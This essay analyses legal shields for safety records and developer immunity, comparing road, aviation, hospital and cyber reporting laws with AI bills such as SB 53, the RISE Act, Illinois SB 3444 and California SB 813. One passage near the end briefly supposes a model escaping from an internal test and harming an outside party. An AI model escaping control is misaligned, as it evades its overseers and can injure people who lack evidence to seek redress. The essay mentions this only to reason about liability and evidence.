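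The court also upheld Congress's power to pass the law. Thomas wrote that Congress could reasonably believe the protection would lead to more diligent data collection, franker discussion of hazards and safer roads. He did not have to find that any of this had happened. The court dismissed the part of the case about the negligence suit because the state courts had not finished with that suit, so it never considered whether the county was to blame for the crash.

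### What the road shield has achieved

Section 409 protects agencies in court. Researchers surveyed every state and the District of Columbia for the 2016 digest. Of the 28 that replied, all but four had used the section, according to the National Academies, and their lawyers usually kept the data out of court. In one New York case, the judge disallowed most of an expert's testimony because it relied entirely on the transport department's files. The judge noted that the expert could have reached similar conclusions from raw data available elsewhere.

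It is much less clear that the section made agencies more candid. Almost forty years after Congress protected the records, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) still describes some agencies as hesitant to commission road safety audits because they fear lawsuits. The National Academies' *Addressing Liability Issues of Proactive Safety Improvements* (2026) found public documents from seven states that recommend "liability neutral" language, which avoids words with unhelpful legal implications. Officials worry that a jury will take "hazardous" or "slippery" as an admission that a road was unsafe.

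Fear of lawsuits may also matter less than agencies say. FHWA's *RSA Legal Issues* summarises an earlier survey that compared states' use of road safety audits with their immunity from suit. The survey found no clear pattern, although it covered few states. If liability were the main obstacle, states with full immunity should have audited more. One respondent said liability was a reason to do a good audit, because the audit would help defend the state when it couldn't afford to fix everything at once.

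The road programme probably saved many lives. The 1995 digest cites a federal estimate that the programme's projects had saved 29,000 lives and prevented more than 600,000 serious injuries since 1974. But section 409 did not exist for most of those years, so the figures are evidence for finding and repairing dangerous roads, not for keeping the records out of court.

The protection can also make a trial unfair. Two of the four agencies that answered the 2026 digest's survey had waived it when the records helped their case. In *Miller v. Utah DOT*, a family sued over a missing median barrier and could not show the jury the road's accident history. The trial judge refused to tell jurors about the federal law or warn them against drawing conclusions from the lack of accident data, and the jury found the department not negligent. Utah's Supreme Court held in 2012 that the judge should have given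 the warning, since it would have reduced the harm to the family's case without hurting the state's.

### Planes, hospitals and cyberattacks

Another American scheme limits how a regulator can use safety reports against the people who file them. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, agreed not to use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The FAA can also change procedures or issue new rules in response to what NASA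 finds.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people trust the arrangement. Flying also became much safer over the same decades, but researchers can't easily separate the effect of the reports from that of better aircraft, training and navigation, because no comparable country went without such reports.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a broader privilege. With narrow exceptions, neither plaintiffs nor regulators can obtain analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects reports from many providers and looks for common causes of harm. As in *Guillen*, the privilege does not cover facts recorded for other reasons. Plaintiffs and regulators can still obtain ordinary medical records, and a state can require a hospital to report an injury separately even if the hospital has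 already analysed it for the organisation.

Hospitals have used the system, but its effect on patients is hard to see. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. In separate reviews, the inspector general estimated that care harmed 27% of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. Hospitals could only begin using the privilege fully between those dates, so any large improvement should have shown up in the second estimate. These figures give little reason to think that the privilege made hospitals much safer, although care might have become worse without it.

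Congress required companies to report cyberattacks and limited how those reports could be used against them in the same law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. Plaintiffs can't obtain or use the report, or any document created solely to prepare it. They can still seek the company's logs, emails and other records. Regulators may not use information obtained solely through the report to take action against the company, unless they accept such reports as a way of meeting their own requirements. But the act expressly lets regulators use the reports to develop new cybersecurity rules.

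The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the regulation that puts this duty into effect, so there is no useful evidence yet on whether the legal protection improves reports. The protection extends to documents created solely for the report, but a company's internal investigation of an attack usually has other purposes too, such as removing the intruders and advising managers. Such an investigation would not be covered, so breach lawyers would still have reason to advise against putting its findings in writing.

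### What SB 53 keeps confidential

Section 409 keeps records out of damages suits but does not protect them from freedom-of-information requests, according to FHWA. California's SB 53 does almost the reverse. It exempts three kinds of document from public-records requests: critical safety incident reports, summaries of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and whistleblower reports. But nothing in SB 53 stops a plaintiff who is suing a developer from requesting the company's own copies in discovery, or stops a prosecutor or legislator from issuing a subpoena.

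The difference reflects the laws' aims. California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and they didn't mention lawsuits. A judge could address the same security concerns with a protective order, as in the Capital One case.

A developer may also black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in the documents it publishes, but it must keep the full versions for five years. A plaintiff can therefore easily identify the missing passages and request them. The developer could still argue in court that those passages are irrelevant or too sensitive to hand over.

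SB 53 does little to limit what the state itself may do with the reports. The attorney general can use them to enforce the law, and the state can pass incident and whistleblower reports to legislators, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies. Before sharing them, it must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. But only state staff with a specific need may see the summaries of internal risks.

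### Immunity for developers that publish

The federal RISE Act would protect developers themselves rather than particular documents. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in June 2025. The bill covers mistakes by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use to serve clients. To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's tests and limitations, publish the instructions that shape its behaviour, and give professionals clear documentation of its known failures.

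Suppose a doctor asks an AI product for a drug dose, receives a figure ten times too high and prescribes it. The patient could still sue the doctor. But if the developer had met the conditions, the patient could sue the developer only for recklessness or worse, even if ordinary care would have prevented the error. The bill would not affect cases like the Raine family's, which involved no professional.

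*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, argues that current law discourages investment by exposing developers to liability even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Lummis denied that the bill created "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This division of responsibility makes sense when a doctor can easily check the tool's answer, but less sense when the doctor is relying on the tool for knowledge they lack.

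The bill would also give developers a reason not to look for problems. A developer that "discovers a new and material failure mode" would have 30 days to update its documents, and could lose its immunity if a missed update caused later harm. This deadline would not apply to failures the developer never discovered. The exception for recklessness would limit deliberate ignorance, but a developer could run fewer tests than it should without being reckless.

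AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have offered developers immunity for much larger disasters. It covered incidents in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have been immune if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

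The threshold would have let victims sue if a developer's carelessness led to 99 serious injuries, but probably not if it led to 100. The public might have gained little new information in return for this immunity, because the bill treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's similar framework. Obeying SB 53 in California might have been enough to earn immunity in Illinois.

OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticised it. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement". OpenAI replied that the approach reduced the risk of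 serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis notes that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan, but a developer that broke its plan would have risked losing its immunity, which could have been a far greater penalty than the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

SB 3444 never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois legislators instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. It requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 doesn't give private citizens a new right to sue over violations, but someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

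### How California's safe harbour shrank

California's SB 813 originally included a safe harbour, but it became law without one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the first version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by AI that a private, state-approved body had certified. By May 2025, legislators had reduced this immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). Plaintiffs in negligence suits already have to prove a lack of reasonable care, so the presumption would have helped developers much less than immunity.

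The version that Newsom signed in September 2026 removed the presumption as well. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which treats an audit only as relevant evidence, so a developer can tell a jury that it paid for one. But the law doesn't make the audit report privileged, so the plaintiff can ask for it and point to every warning the developer ignored. Failing to meet one of the law's standards also does not by itself make a company liable.

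Fathom sponsored the bill, and its other supporters included the Omidyar Network and several AI safety groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records opposition from TechNet, a technology trade group, which warned of conflicting standards in different states. The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably asked whether the standards would be only advisory or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". Industry groups had earlier argued that California lacked the standards and qualified auditors needed for independent audits. SB 813 would provide for both, which would weaken that argument against making audits mandatory.

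Nine days after signing the law, Newsom asked for advice on making audits compulsory for large developers, which shows that developers have little assurance a voluntary scheme will stay voluntary.

### What injured people would lose

The main objection to these shields is that they protect a company at the expense of the people it injures. A victim who can't obtain the best evidence may lose a valid claim. If companies expect this, they have less reason to prevent injuries. Immunity is worse for victims than an evidence rule, because it defeats their claim even if they can prove it with other evidence.

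Supporters can answer that the evidence might not exist without the legal protection. If a county would never have listed its dangerous intersections without it, the Guillens lose nothing when the list is barred from court, and the repairs may save someone else. This argument is convincing only where the protection leads to more safety work. Experience with roads and hospitals suggests that people will use the protection once they have it, but not that it greatly improves safety.

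The argument also depends on victims being able to get the facts elsewhere. After a road accident, the police usually have a report and anyone can inspect the intersection, but when a model escapes from an internal test, outsiders may have almost no evidence of it. A rule modelled on *Guillen* would protect the incident report the developer wrote for the state, but not the model's activity logs or the test results the developer kept for ordinary engineering. A victim such as Hugging Face could still use its own records.

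The hardest document to classify would be the developer's investigation of what went wrong. If the shield covered it, engineers could write frankly, but victims might have to reconstruct the failure from millions of log entries. If it didn't, victims would have a better chance of obtaining a written explanation, but the company might not write one. The European Union avoids this choice by presuming a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence, but that also depends on the evidence existing.

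Counties also have a stronger claim to protection than AI developers do. A county inherits its roads, can't close every dangerous one and must rank repairs that it can't yet afford. A developer can usually delay a model's release if a test reveals a serious flaw. Letting it escape liability for a danger it found and ignored would reward it for releasing the model anyway.

A narrower shield could avoid some of these problems. It could protect the required report and a frank investigation while guaranteeing plaintiffs access to the underlying logs and test results. A company that used a protected report in its own defence would have to hand over its other protected reports, so it couldn't disclose only the helpful ones. Following *Miller*, judges could also tell jurors not to treat the missing report as evidence that the product was safe. In the simple model of a company's decision to test,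 such a shield would reduce the extra liability that a written record creates but leave the company liable for the harm itself.

### Which kind of creep each shield stops

The table compares the protections. The RISE Act and SB 3444 did not become law.

| Protection | Effect on private lawsuits | Effect on government |
|---|---|---|
| Section 409, roads | Keeps programme records out of damages suits | No limit on new rules |
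| NASA aviation reports | Removes names, which makes reports harder to use | Limits punishment of those who report, but not new rules |
| Patient-safety act | Makes the safety analysis privileged | Regulators generally can't obtain the analysis, but can write rules from other evidence |
| Cyber reporting act | Keeps the report and its drafts out | Limits action against the reporting company; allows new rules |
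| SB 53 | None | Allows enforcement and sharing with legislators |
| RISE Act | Immunity for some errors in professional use | No limit on new rules |
| SB 3444 | Immunity for some catastrophes | No limit on new rules |
| SB 813 | Makes an audit relevant evidence | No limit on new rules |

Several of these protections would stop or reduce liability creep, but none prevents regulatory creep. The cyber reporting act comes closest because it stops regulators from using a company's report directly against it, but officials who read many reports of the same weakness can still write a rule requiring every company to fix it. The patient-safety act keeps more information from regulators, but they can still demand separate reports, and legislators can still set new standards.

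Keeping reports from the public doesn't solve this problem either. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend that developers publish summaries of how they use their most capable models internally and give regulators the sensitive details privately. They concede that this "cannot remove the risk that regulators or third parties find internal practices concerning". In their view, developers still benefit from finding such practices before they lead to an accident or a penalty.

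A legislature could promise not to add duties, but a later one could repeal the promise. Even federal preemption would stop regulatory creep only in the states. A shield against lawsuits may also make new regulation more likely. If the shield works, companies will write franker reports and officials will learn of more dangers. And if victims can no longer hold a company to account in court, legislators will have a stronger reason to regulate it directly.
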